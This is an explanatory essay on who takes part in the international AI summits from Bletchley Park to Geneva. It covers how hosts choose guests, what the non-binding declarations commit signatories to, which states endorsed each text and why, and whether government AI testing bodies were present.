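# Who takes part in international AI summits, and what it means when technical evaluators are absent

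## The summits, the evaluation bodies and what taking part means

At international AI summits, heads of government, ministers, company executives and researchers discuss how the world should govern artificial intelligence. The first took place in November 2023 at Bletchley Park in England. About 150 representatives attended, according to the UK Government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). Three more summits have followed, in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi, and at each a group of governments endorsed a joint political text. Over the same years, several governments founded public bodies that test AI systems for dangerous abilities. The summits and the testing bodies have a common origin, which is one reason observers notice when the testers are missing from a summit.

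*From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) traces the idea of a British AI summit to 2018, when a House of Lords committee proposed a London meeting on the ethical use of AI by the end of 2019. The meeting did not happen by that date. Britain meanwhile adopted a light-touch policy, under which existing regulators dealt with uses of AI rather than the underlying technology. When ChatGPT arrived in late 2022, that policy began to look insufficient. In response, the government founded an AI Safety Institute to monitor the risks and hosted the summit, but it did not regulate the developers of the most advanced systems.

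| Date | Host | Official name | Main text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 November 2023 | United Kingdom (Bletchley Park) | AI Safety Summit | Bletchley Declaration |
| 21–22 May 2024 | Republic of Korea, with the United Kingdom as co-host (Seoul and online) | AI Seoul Summit | Seoul Declaration, with a Statement of Intent as its annex; Seoul Ministerial Statement |
| 10–11 February 2025 | France, with India as co-chair (Paris) | AI Action Summit | Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet |
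| 18–19 February 2026 | India (New Delhi) | AI Impact Summit | AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi |
| 21–22 June 2027 | Switzerland (Geneva) | Geneva AI Summit | None yet |

The New Delhi dates are those on the declaration. The wider event began on 16 February and lasted most of the week. It drew very large crowds and felt like a trade fair. BAKOM, the Swiss communications office, has published a venue and a theme, "Bridging Innovation and Trust", for the Geneva summit in *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026). The United Arab Emirates will host in 2028, according to Digital Watch's *Geneva to host 2027 global AI summit* (2026).

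No permanent organisation runs the summit series. Shortly before the Paris meeting, Velasco, Martinet and colleagues (2025) called it "an improvised sequence of summits" in *The Future of the AI Summit Series* and noted that it depends heavily on each host's ability to organise a complex event quickly. They saw the lack of formal structure as partly a strength, since governments kept meeting anyway. The lack of structure also means that no rules define what a participant is.

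### What a declaration is, and what it is not

A declaration is a non-binding political text that states or international organisations endorse at a summit by formally agreeing to be listed under it. Journalists and officials usually call this "signing", which is acceptable as long as readers do not mistake the declaration for a treaty.

The summit declarations oblige countries to do very little. In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK Government, 2023), the countries "affirm", "recognise" and "resolve", and they qualify their intentions five times with "as appropriate" or "where appropriate". They set no penalties and appointed nobody to check compliance. The *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (Embassy of India, Belgrade, 2026) is even more explicit, using the word "voluntary" ten times in a short text.

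Unlike a summit declaration, a treaty creates obligations in international law for the states that ratify it, and ratification often requires a vote in parliament. A state that ignores a declaration breaks no law and risks, at worst, embarrassment at the next summit. When the summit series began at Bletchley Park, a treaty on AI, human rights and democracy was being negotiated at the Council of Europe, a European human rights organisation separate from the European Union. The British and other governments at the summit welcomed the negotiations.

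Governments still take some care over these texts. The European Union classes them as "non-binding instruments" and has a procedure for them. *Endorsement of the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial intelligence* (Council of the European Union, 2025) sets out how this worked for the Paris statement. The European Commission, the EU's executive, needed the member states' authority to negotiate the statement and then their approval to endorse it. Officials followed the same procedure for the New Delhi text a year later, under the heading *Declaration to be endorsed by the Commission on behalf of the Union* (Austrian Parliament, 2026).

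Company commitments are a separate kind of text, in which AI developers make voluntary promises about their own conduct. In Seoul, 16 organisations agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. According to The Korea Times (2024), they promised not to develop highly advanced AI beyond human control if they cannot mitigate the risks. Governments did not adopt that promise. In the declaration, reprinted in the Australian Government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), the leaders only "note" the commitments, which in diplomatic English means acknowledging that they exist. Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI 'for growth and good' endorsed at global summit* (2026) reports that New Delhi also had a voluntary set of Frontier AI Impact Commitments separate from its declaration. The separation was less clear in Paris, where the signatories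 listed in the Élysée's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) include states, universities, consumer groups and one AI company, Hugging Face.

The phrase "frontier AI", used in both sets of company commitments, goes back to the Bletchley Park summit. The countries there used it mainly for "highly capable general-purpose AI models" that match or exceed the most advanced models of the day, but also included narrow systems with similarly harmful capabilities. A model at the frontier in November 2023 is far behind it now, so a promise about frontier AI applies to different systems each year.

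### What an evaluation body does

An evaluation body is an organisation that tests AI systems for capabilities and risks. Some are private, such as the security firm Irregular, and others belong to governments. The usual generic name for government bodies founded from 2023 on is "AI safety institute", although the two best known have since dropped "safety" from their names. The British one is now the AI Security Institute (the UK institute, for short) and the American one is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (the US centre).

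For example, the UK institute tested how well Claude Mythos Preview, a model that the American developer Anthropic announced in April 2026, could attack computer networks. The testers gave it "capture-the-flag" exercises, which involve breaking into a practice system and retrieving a hidden piece of text. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the model succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. The testers also tried it on a simulated company network where a complete attack takes 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to full control, and would take a human an estimated 20 hours. The model completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

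The figures come from a practice network, not a real company with defenders on duty, so they describe the model's skill more than they predict damage. A diplomat could not have produced them by reading Anthropic's announcement, because someone had to build the network, run the model on it repeatedly and count the results.

The timing of a test matters as much as its content, because a developer can still change or delay a launch if problems are found early enough. The blog of the UK institute (AISI) lists joint British and American pre-release tests from late 2024 of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 and, in its *Safety overview* (2026), rated it "Critical" for cyber capability, the first of its models to reach that level. The UK institute had tested the model before release, according to a Cabinet Office spokesperson quoted in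 ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*.

Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without giving the British institute access beforehand, the first time it had left the institute out. It was free to do so because testing in Britain is voluntary. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, has defended that arrangement but declined to rule out making testing a legal duty, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026). Testing in the US is also voluntary, but by May 2026 every major US developer had signed up and the US centre had completed more than 40 assessments, according to SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026).

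Governments wanted such bodies mainly because the capabilities of frontier models, as the countries at Bletchley Park put it, "are not fully understood and are therefore hard to predict". A government that cannot test a model has to rely on the developer's account of what the model can do. So the countries put "developing relevant public sector capability" on their agenda, and the British government described its new institute to the UK Parliament in almost the same words. Six months later, the leaders in Seoul backed efforts to create or expand such institutes and link them. This led to the Network to which the UK institute and the US centre belong.

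The most practical promise of Bletchley Park for these bodies is in a statement on safety testing, separate from the declaration. On 2 November, the day after the countries agreed to the declaration, a smaller group of governments and companies agreed on the plan recorded in that statement, for state-led testing of the next generation of models before release.

### The acts that make up participation

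"Took part in the summit" can refer to at least seven different things:

- Being invited. The host asks a state, company or organisation to come. The guest may decline.
- Attending. Somebody is present, in the room or on a screen. In Seoul the leaders met by video and the ministers in person.
- Speaking. UN Secretary-General António Guterres addressed the Seoul summit, as China Daily reported, but the UN is not among the endorsers of the Seoul texts.
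- Drafting. Officials propose, strike out or soften words in the text before anyone endorses it.
- Endorsing. A state agrees to be listed. Someone with authority has to do this: for the EU in New Delhi it fell to Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen, according to European Commission's *European Union endorses Leaders' Declaration at AI Summit in India* (2026).
- Pledging. A company or government promises something specific about its own conduct, as the 16 organisations did in Seoul.
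- Following up. Whoever made a promise acts on it afterwards, or reports back. The companies that pledged in Seoul were due to present their plans for managing risks in Paris, as Velasco and colleagues point out.

Attending a summit and endorsing its declaration are separate acts. New Zealand is not on the list of countries represented at Bletchley Park in November 2023, but it joined the declaration on 23 October 2024. The United States and the United Kingdom attended the Paris summit but refused to sign its declaration, The Tribune reported.

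Outsiders see drafting less than any other part of a summit, and most of it is finished before the leaders arrive. For the Paris statement, the European Commission received authority to negotiate on 2 December 2024. Officials of the member states discussed drafts in a Brussels working party on 14, 21 and 31 January and could send written comments. They received the final version on 4 February. The vote closed on 6 February with every member state in favour, according to the Council of the European Union's *End of written procedure* (2025), and the summit opened four days later.

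New Delhi followed much the same course. The Council of the European Union's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), a revised draft, circulated in Brussels on 10 February 2026, eight days before the summit officially opened. It has the placeholders "A", "B" and "C" where the endorsing countries would later be listed, but otherwise matches the published declaration sentence for sentence, apart from corrections to grammar, spelling and the like. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) noted that publication slipped from Friday to late Saturday, but the substance did not change. Attending the summit, even for the whole week, is therefore not evidence of having influenced the text.

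### Three ways for a body to be absent

A delegation is the group of officials a government sends to speak and negotiate for it. Many people at a summit belong to no delegation. For example, Jason Kwon of OpenAI and Tom Lue of Google DeepMind joined the ministers' session in Seoul, according to Philippine News Agency's *Seoul summit adopts joint ministerial statement on safe, innovative AI*, but the resulting statement came only from the ministers.

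An evaluation body can be "absent" from a summit in three ways. Its staff may not be in the delegation, in which case nobody from the body speaks for the government in the negotiations, and the negotiators have no tester with them to consult. Its staff may not be in the host city at all, and so also miss the side events and the conversations with developers and foreign colleagues. Or they may have had no part in the drafting. This third kind of absence is the hardest to detect, because drafts pass between ministries weeks before the summit and rarely become public with the commenters' names attached. Staff can also contribute to a draft without travelling to the summit. For example, an expert in a European capital could have commented on the Paris statement through the national ministry in January and stayed at home in February.

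In the best-known case, the US delegation to the Paris summit in February 2025 included no staff from the US centre, then still called the AI Safety Institute. Even so, some of them may have been in Paris that week, or someone in Washington may have shown them a draft.

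## Who is invited, and who decides

The summit series has no members. Each host government draws up its own guest list, so it makes the first decision about who takes part, usually before negotiations on the declaration begin. Velasco and colleagues write that the host has "typically held the prerogative to determine participation". The host also sets the agenda, so the same officials choose the topics and the people to discuss them.

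The host invites a government, but that government decides whether to send a president, a junior minister or someone who tests models. Some countries have sent heads of state to the AI summits and others lower-level officials, which according to Velasco and colleagues can create tension and make some governments look less committed than others. They recommend following the G20 and APEC, the forum of Pacific Rim economies, where governments know in advance what rank the host expects and how to compose a delegation. An AI summit host that wanted testers in the room could not put them into another country's delegation, but it could ask governments to bring them or invite the testing bodies as separate guests.

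### From 28 guests to more than 100 countries

The British government invited 27 countries and the European Union to the first day of the summit at Bletchley Park. Besides the United States and China, the list included countries that are not AI powers, such as Chile, Kenya, the Philippines and Rwanda. The leaders' session on the second day had a shorter guest list, drawn from the first day's.

The invitation to China caused a dispute in Britain. Liz Truss, the former prime minister, asked her successor, Rishi Sunak, to withdraw it, arguing that Beijing treats AI as a means of state control and a tool of national security. Other Conservative politicians also objected. A few days before the summit, Sunak replied that no AI strategy could be serious without at least trying to engage all the leading AI powers. China sent a vice-minister of science and technology, who attended the first day. But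 China was not in the smaller group on the second day, which discussed testing models before release, the part of the summit closest to the work of the new testing bodies.

The Seoul summit kept the same format and nearly the same participants. Velasco and colleagues write that the same 28 took part, but the ministers' statement also lists Mexico and New Zealand, which were not at Bletchley Park. A May 2026 briefing paper from UVEK, the Swiss department preparing the Geneva summit, describes Seoul as smaller than Bletchley Park, with lower-ranking attendees (UVEK, 2026).

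The Paris summit was much larger. Shortly before it opened, the organisers expected more than 90 countries to attend, and the final statement refers to participants from over 100. The organisers in New Delhi also counted more than 100 countries.

| Meeting | Who chose the participants | Attendance |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, 2023 | United Kingdom | 28 invited participants, plus the host |
| Seoul, 2024 | Republic of Korea and United Kingdom | About the same group |
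| Paris, 2025 | France | Participants from over 100 countries |
| New Delhi, 2026 | India | More than 100 countries |
| UN Dialogue, Geneva, July 2026 | Nobody; all 193 UN member states could come | People from more than 170 countries |

The Bletchley Park figure counts the governments (and the EU) that received an invitation, while the Paris figure counts the countries that participants of every kind came from. A country whose only participant was a professor or a start-up founder could therefore be included in the Paris figure. The summits clearly grew, but the number of governments taking part in negotiations probably grew by less than the figures suggest.

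### Civil society and the guest list

Two days before the Bletchley Park summit, more than 100 organisations and individuals published an open letter to Sunak. The Trades Union Congress, the federation of British trade unions, was one of the organisers. The signatories called the summit a missed opportunity. They complained that it was a closed event, dominated by large technology companies and focused on speculative future dangers, and that it had marginalised the workers and communities AI was already affecting, for example through automated decisions about hiring or credit.

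The government answered that it had invited civil society groups, and it had also arranged discussions beforehand with bodies such as the Royal Society and the British Academy. Both sides had a point. Some research and campaign groups did attend, including the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI. But with around 150 people at the venue, the host had to choose a few organisations to represent a very large public, and a trade union federation was not an obvious one to leave out.

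France responded to this kind of criticism by holding affiliated events and setting up open working groups in the months before the Paris summit. Velasco and colleagues regard this as one way to bring in outside voices. They also warn that a possible steering committee for the summit series would achieve little if its non-governmental members were only tokens.

Later complaints have been more about results than admission. The *Geneva 2027 AI Summit Roadmap*, published in April 2026 by the Swiss peace and technology foundation ICT4Peace, reports on consultations about the next summit. It describes "clear frustration" with summits that produce principles but no implementation. Contributors asked for practical help, such as audit templates, pilot projects and tools for small companies. Admitting more people would not by itself resolve that complaint.

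### Four ways to choose participants

Velasco and colleagues set out four models for selecting the countries at a summit.

Under the present system, host-driven selection, the host decides who is invited. It can act fast and fit the list to its agenda, but the list may change from year to year and the host may seem to favour its friends. In one variant, the host would consult the previous and next hosts about the list, which would also give the next organisers six months to a year to prepare.

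Curated membership means a fixed group of countries that meet agreed criteria, such as AI development or regulation. One tentative suggestion is a threshold for computing operations. Members would know each other and might make firmer commitments, and outsiders would know what they had to do to join. But somebody has to write the criteria, and a few powerful states could dominate the group.

A blended model combines a permanent core with guests whom the host picks. The G7 already works roughly like this. France involved India, Kenya, South Korea, Brazil and Egypt in the June 2026 G7 summit at Évian (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*). The core gives continuity and the guests bring other perspectives, though the two groups may well resent each other because the guests can see that they aren't permanent members.

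With universal participation, any country may attend. Nobody can then complain of exclusion, and the results have broad legitimacy. But agreement gets harder, the agenda gets broader, and the final text may have little substance.

### The two-track proposal

The paper recommends a mix of the second and third models. Track 1 would cover the governance of the most advanced AI. Its members would be a core group of countries, and leading AI companies would also take part, perhaps as observers. Membership would depend on criteria that the group reviews periodically: national AI capabilities, jurisdiction over the developers of the most advanced systems, concentration of expert talent, and existing or planned regulation. Track 2 would cover AI in the public interest and admit a wider set of countries, invited by the host or proposed by a steering committee of Track 1 members.

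A rotating group of the past, present and next hosts would connect one summit to the next by planning the agenda together over several years, within a roadmap that the Track 1 committee keeps up to date. Each host would still set the Track 2 agenda and have the final word on what its own summit produces.

Velasco and colleagues name 16 possible members of Track 1: Australia, Canada, China, the European Union, France, Germany, India, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, Singapore, South Korea, Spain, the United Arab Emirates, the United Kingdom and the United States. All of them were at Bletchley Park. The list leaves out the other 13 participants there, including Brazil, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda and Switzerland, and has no African or Latin American member. Only Track 1 members could bid to host, so Switzerland could not have hosted the 2027 summit under these rules unless the core group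 had admitted it first.

The list is only illustrative. The criteria sound technical, but no formula turns them into a list of countries, so a state just below the cutoff will regard its exclusion as political. The memo acknowledges that determining who counts as "AI-leading" is not straightforward. Henry de Zoete, one of its main authors, led the British government's work on the Bletchley Park summit, and a co-author works on policy at Google DeepMind, which would presumably get a place in Track 1. The memo states that not every author agrees with every recommendation.

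The easiest way to bring technical knowledge into Track 1 would be to rely on the Network of government testing bodies, but China does not belong to it. Velasco and colleagues warn that relying heavily on the Network could make China and other non-members feel excluded and less willing to engage. Even a host that invites only a core group may therefore have to choose between more expertise and a wider range of states.

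### The UN Dialogue

The United Nations held the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance on 6 and 7 July 2026 at Palexpo, the Geneva exhibition centre where the Swiss will hold their summit a year later. According to Tanner and colleagues, it was the first international forum on AI to give a seat to all 193 UN members, together with companies, civil society and researchers. Some members may not have attended, as a news agency report in La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026) put the attendance at several thousand people from more than 170 countries.

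The UN General Assembly created the Dialogue by resolution, and no host chose which states to invite. Two diplomats, from El Salvador and Estonia, chaired it. People who could not travel could send written submissions, and the UN received more than 1,500 during six months of consultations. Each of the four themes had its own plenary session, and another plenary included groups other than governments.

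Even so, some governments thought the UN should do more for those groups. The Swiss minister Albert Rösti, speaking for about 40 countries, called there for a "genuinely multi-stakeholder" process and said the UN should set an example in its own practices (Swissinfo, *Swiss minister calls for 'genuinely multi-stakeholder' process in AI governance*, 2026). Even when every state can take part in a meeting, companies, researchers and campaigners may be unsure how much their presence counts.

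An open invitation also doesn't determine how seriously a government takes the meeting. The United States took part at working level, with a speech by a senior adviser from the White House science office. Two weeks later, policy experts discussed the Dialogue at a private meeting that Tanner and colleagues summarise without naming speakers. More than one expert saw the Dialogue as the first real opportunity for governments of the Global South to shape AI governance. Others found the discussion abstract. They also noted that the Dialogue has little time, since the General Assembly has so far provided for only one more session, in New York in May 2027.

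### A small group or everyone?

Proponents of a small group can point to the concentration of AI computing power in two countries. The UN Panel, whose first report the Dialogue discussed, put the American share of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers at roughly 75% and the Chinese share at 15%. Two governments therefore have jurisdiction over about nine tenths of it, and a rule on training or testing frontier models that both accept would cover most of the activity it is meant to govern. If either refuses, the agreement of 150 other states would not make up for that. A small group also lets officials discuss sensitive details, such as exactly how a new model breaks into networks, which they could not do in front of several thousand people. Speed matters too, because models improve from month to month and a forum that meets for two days a year after long consultations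 will often be discussing last year's systems. Countries outside the group could still speak at the UN and in other bodies.

The case for universal membership is that AI affects countries whether or not they develop it. A model trained in California can help someone attack a hospital in Ghana, and the Ghanaian government has to deal with the result even if the country has no AI laboratory. A group selected for capability consists largely of states whose companies profit from AI, which makes it poorly suited to decide what risks everybody else should bear. Velasco and colleagues quote the familiar charge of "a small club of rich countries making decisions for the rest of the world". Founding members also tend to stay even as countries' capabilities change. The UN Panel's report, as Tanner and colleagues summarise it, describes the divide between countries as one of capacity to influence AI's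 development, not just of access to the technology. Excluding countries that lack capability would deepen that divide. Countries excluded from one forum can also join another. In July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish a World AI Cooperation Organization, which China had proposed.

The case for a small group depends on what the meeting is supposed to produce. It is stronger when the goal is an arrangement to test models before release, because only a few governments have developers to deal with and staff who can do the testing. But the case is weak for a text presented as a statement of what humanity wants from AI. The Bletchley Park summit tried to produce both with one short guest list. The two-track proposal would separate them, which seems sensible, but countries in Track 2 would have good reason to question why the core group should control its own membership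 and decide who may host.

Neither model guarantees that technical evaluators will attend. Governments could fill a core group of capable countries entirely with diplomats, or they could send every evaluation body in the world to a universal forum.

### What Switzerland plans for 2027

The way Geneva became the next host shows how informal the series still is. The Swiss government, the Federal Council, put the country forward in June 2025 and began to work with India, according to its *Switzerland to host a global summit on artificial intelligence in 2027* (2025). In January 2026 it confirmed the offer but left the final decision to the summit in New Delhi, according to its *AI Summit 2027* (2026). President Guy Parmelin announced there, at a session of heads of state and ministers, that Switzerland was ready, and spoke of working with the United Arab Emirates, the host for 2028, Swissinfo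 (2026) reported. India, Switzerland and the Emirates somewhat resemble the group of three hosts that Velasco and colleagues proposed, but without its formal powers.

The main organisational decisions followed on 12 August. The Swiss Federal Council's *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) lists governments, international organisations, the academic and business communities and civil society as participants. It gives no number of countries or criteria for inviting them, and does not list evaluation bodies separately. Fabiola Gianotti, a former head of the physics laboratory CERN, coordinates the preparations as the government's Delegate for the summit. Her tasks include attracting high-level participants from Switzerland and abroad. Rösti's department (UVEK in German, DETEC in English) leads the work within the administration.

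The government estimates the cost of the main event at about 6 million Swiss francs. Rösti is confident that the summit will succeed despite this rather small budget, according to Netzwoche's *Bundesrat Albert Rösti und Digitalswitzerland machen die Schweiz fit für den KI-Gipfel* (2026). Sponsors may contribute, but the Federal Council has promised that their money will not influence the strategic direction, the official agenda or the political outcomes, a list that does not include invitations.

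People without an invitation will probably find it easiest to take part in "Road to Geneva", a series of events and consultations in the months before the summit. BAKOM describes them as open to governments, businesses, researchers and civil society. Rösti has said that Switzerland wants to stress everyone's participation in AI, including that of developing countries. In *From New Delhi to Geneva*, a February 2026 statement, the Swiss ambassador Thomas Schneider promised to help communities with fewer resources find their way among the many existing forums. But Rösti has also said that the summit's most important goal is to show that Switzerland offers the best basis for investing in AI projects, and that goal favours different guests.

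Since October, members of parliament have pressed for a more ambitious summit. Schurter (2026), in *Bundesrat Rösti will schwache KI-Regulierung*, reported that members from all parliamentary groups wanted global AI risks at its centre. In November the government opposed a motion calling for international rules on severe AI risks, while sharing some of its concerns, according to Inside IT's *Bundesrat lehnt ersten Vorstoss zum KI-Gipfel ab* (2026). But after some initial hesitation, it now recommends accepting a cross-party motion for greater ambition and matching funding, writes the Green politician Gerhard Andrey (2026) in *Parldigi direkt*, a column of 25 November that does not say how much funding this would mean. Andrey argues that developers still largely check their own models, and that the Swiss national test institute for cybersecurity could become an independent body whose findings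 on AI count internationally.

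## Which states signed which declaration, and what a signature shows

Switzerland can decide who comes to Geneva in 2027, but each government there will decide for itself whether to endorse the text. Every government at Bletchley Park endorsed the declaration, but China, Britain and India have each left at least one later text unsigned. The United States signed, then refused, then signed again in a little over two years. The Seoul summit produced two texts, so there are five lists of signatories to compare.

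| Text | Endorsers | US | China | UK | EU | India |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | 28 states and the EU; New Zealand joined in October 2024 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul Declaration (leaders), 21 May 2024 | 10 states and the EU | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement, 22 May 2024 | 27 states and the EU | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
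| Paris statement, February 2025 | 58 countries at the close; 64 signatories in a later count that includes the EU and the African Union Commission | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| New Delhi Declaration, February 2026 | 90 states, the EU and one UN agency (as of 31 May 2026) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Of the five, only the EU is on every list.

### Reading the lists

The Bletchley Declaration has no signature page. The UK Government's published version lists the endorsers under the words "The countries represented were", so the same list also records who attended. One list can serve both purposes only when everyone present agrees to the declaration. Six EU member states attended in their own right, and the other 21 took part in the declaration only through the EU.

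In Seoul, the leaders and the ministers endorsed separate texts on successive days, and the Australian Government reprinted both. The G7 countries, the EU, Australia, Singapore and South Korea endorsed the leaders' text, the Seoul Declaration. *Safety Testing* (2023), the UK government's statement on testing models before release from the second day at Bletchley Park, lists the same eleven names. The Seoul Declaration therefore came from an existing small group that had not included India. India is probably missing from the leaders' text because it was not invited, not because it refused to sign, since it endorsed the ministers' statement the next day.

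Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* also puts the ministers' group at 27 governments and the EU. Compared with Bletchley Park, the group adds Mexico and New Zealand and lacks Brazil, China and Ireland. Nobody seems to have read Ireland's absence as a position on AI, which is a reason to be cautious about reading China's absence as one.

Counts of the Paris signatories differ. According to The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* (2025), 58 countries had signed on the closing day. HCAMag's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI* gives 64 signatories, including the Vatican, the EU and the African Union Commission. If the first figure covered only states, the two unions account for part of the difference and late joiners for the rest. The statement's opening words give attendance as over 100 countries, roughly 40 of which did not sign. The attendance figure was still a placeholder,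 "XX", in the version of the Élysée text that circulated in Brussels on 7 February.

For New Delhi, published totals run from 88 to 92. Nearly all of them were right on the day:

| Date | Total | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 21 February 2026 | 88 | 86 states and two organisations |
| Between 21 and 24 February | 89 | Bangladesh |
| 24 February | 91 | Costa Rica and Guatemala |
| By 31 May, probably by 12 March | 92 | Colombia |

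Deccan Chronicle's *India AI Impact Summit* (2026) reported the first breakdown of signatories, which India's IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, gave at the close of the summit. The two organisations in it are the EU and the UN's International Fund for Agricultural Development (IFAD). The Indian ministry's next announcement, reported in IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026), added three countries, bringing the total to 91. The list on the website of the Embassy of India in Belgrade has 89 entries and includes only one of the three, Bangladesh, so it apparently dates from the days between the two announcements. Global Government Forum's figure of 89 countries and the EU matches the total of 91 if IFAD is left out.

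The fullest list, from India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026), had 92 endorsers as of 31 May 2026, 90 of them states. It adds Colombia, which had probably joined by 12 March, when Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) described the United States as joining 91 other countries and organisations.

The 92 entries on the New Delhi list include the EU and its 27 members, which together make up almost a third of the total. The list is longer than the earlier ones but does not include everyone on them. Nigeria and Türkiye endorsed both the Bletchley Declaration and the Seoul ministers' statement but are not on it.

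### China in Seoul

Before the Seoul summit, South Korean officials told reporters that China would not join the leaders' video session but would send a representative to the ministers' meeting. China therefore had no obvious opportunity to endorse the leaders' declaration. Its absence from the ministers' statement is harder to explain, because a Chinese representative was expected at the meeting where the other governments agreed to it.

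Beijing does not appear to have given a public reason, and the text offers only limited clues. China would have been unlikely to accept the leaders' call for action "to protect and promote democratic values", but the ministers left that phrase out. The ministers did write about catastrophic misuse and loss of human control, but China had already accepted at Bletchley Park that "serious, even catastrophic, harm" was possible. A more plausible obstacle is the ministers' plan to share evaluation datasets through their AI safety institutes. China had no such institute in May 2024, and even if it had, it might not have wanted to share test data with the American and British ones. Or China's representative may have had no authority to endorse anything.

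China has been readier to endorse texts about access to AI. At Bletchley Park its vice-minister, Wu Zhaohui, said countries of any size have equal rights to develop and use AI. China endorsed the Paris and New Delhi texts, which are much closer to that position than the Seoul texts. Its record is consistent with a policy of favouring wide access and avoiding arrangements built around the G7, but a single unexplained absence is weak evidence for such a policy.

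### Paris: two refusals with different reasons

Vice President J. D. Vance presented the American position in Paris on 11 February 2025, three weeks after the Trump administration took office. He said he had come to talk about AI opportunity rather than AI safety. He argued that the future of AI would go to those who build and would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety".

Vance said that American AI should remain the world standard and that the United States wanted to be the partner other countries chose. He warned that excessive regulation could kill a new industry just as it was taking off, and he named European rules on online content and data protection as a burden on American firms. He said that AI should stay free of ideological bias and that governments should not use it for censorship. He also said the administration would pursue growth that made workers more productive instead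 of replacing them.

Besides complaining about red tape, Vance suggested that when large established companies ask for safety rules, listeners should consider whether the rules would protect the public or the companies. He also warned governments against technology partnerships with authoritarian states, which he said would give those states a way into the governments' information infrastructure. China attended the summit and signed the statement that Vance's government turned down.

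The speech was about American policy in general and did not go through the statement line by line, so any account of which words the Americans could not accept is partly guesswork. Two obvious candidates are "inclusive" and "sustainable", terms in the title that the new administration was removing from its own policies. Others are the signatories' call for stronger AI governance through a "global dialogue" and their warning against "market concentration", both reported by The Brussels Times. Most of the companies with a large share of the AI market are American.

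Vance objected to the direction such texts were taking, but Britain refused to sign because it thought this one did not go far enough. A government spokesperson said Britain agreed with much of the statement but found that it lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not adequately address the harder questions about national security. The prime minister's office denied that Britain was following the United States, and Britain joined other initiatives at the summit on sustainable AI and cybersecurity.

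Observers had reason to doubt the British explanation. Keir Starmer's government was trying to stay on good terms with a new American president, and refusing alone would have been awkward for either country. But within days Britain gave the UK institute its present name and a stronger focus on crime and national security, which fits the stated reason. Britain may have had both motives. The signature list shows only that two allies did not sign, and a reader with only the list would probably conclude, wrongly, that they had the same objection.

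### New Delhi: why the United States signed

A year later the same administration endorsed the New Delhi Declaration but was no less opposed to global governance of AI. Michael Kratsios, the head of the American delegation, told the summit that the United States would "totally reject" it. The White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) summarised his message as rejecting global governance in favour of "real AI sovereignty". In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (2026), Kratsios presented this as a continuation of Vance's effort in Paris to move the conversation from safety to opportunity.

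Brookings explains the American endorsement by the declaration's wording. The text refers throughout to "voluntary" and "non-binding" frameworks, so the endorsement may show some openness to voluntary cooperation, even though Washington opposes binding rules and new international bodies. Kratsios called both regulatory and non-regulatory frameworks a "necessity", though he was referring to national policy.

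The non-binding form cannot be the whole explanation, however, because the Paris statement was not binding either. The subject had also changed. The New Delhi text is mostly about spreading AI: access to computing resources, skills, scientific cooperation and the copying of successful applications from one country to another. These aims are easy to reconcile with selling American technology, which the US delegation had come to New Delhi to do. Kratsios told the governments there that "the gold standard in AI is made in America" and argued that buying it would help them gain strategic autonomy. The delegation promoted an export programme in which partner countries would build their own AI services on American chips, cloud computing and models. It also announced new ways to finance the exports and a US Tech Corps within the Peace Corps, the American volunteer service, to help put the systems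 to use abroad.

Endorsing the declaration committed governments to little. They only "take note of" a charter, platform or set of principles six times in the text, and they promise to cooperate "while respecting national sovereignty", which was the theme the United States pressed that week. Refusing to endorse it would have annoyed the Indian hosts for no clear gain.

Britain's change of position is harder to explain from its own statements. It refused to sign in Paris on the grounds that the declaration lacked clarity on governance and did not address national security. Those objections applied at least as strongly in New Delhi, where the declaration has one short section on secure and trusted AI and does not discuss national security, yet Britain endorsed it. Britain may have expected less from a summit about economic development. Or its objections may have been enough in Paris only because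 the United States also refused, and in New Delhi the United States signed.

### Military AI, Shanghai and Pax Silica

Governments have signed other international texts on AI over the same period, which helps distinguish governments that dislike signing in general from those that dislike a particular text.

The closest parallel is a separate series of summits on responsible military AI. At the first, in The Hague in 2023, the United States and China supported a call for responsible use. In Seoul in September 2024, about 60 countries endorsed a "blueprint for action", including the United States but not China. The third summit took place in A Coruña, Spain, on 4 and 5 February 2026. According to press reports, 35 of the 85 countries attending signed. Britain, France, Germany and South Korea did, but the United States and China did not. The text set out 20 principles, including human responsibility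 for AI-powered weapons and clear chains of command.

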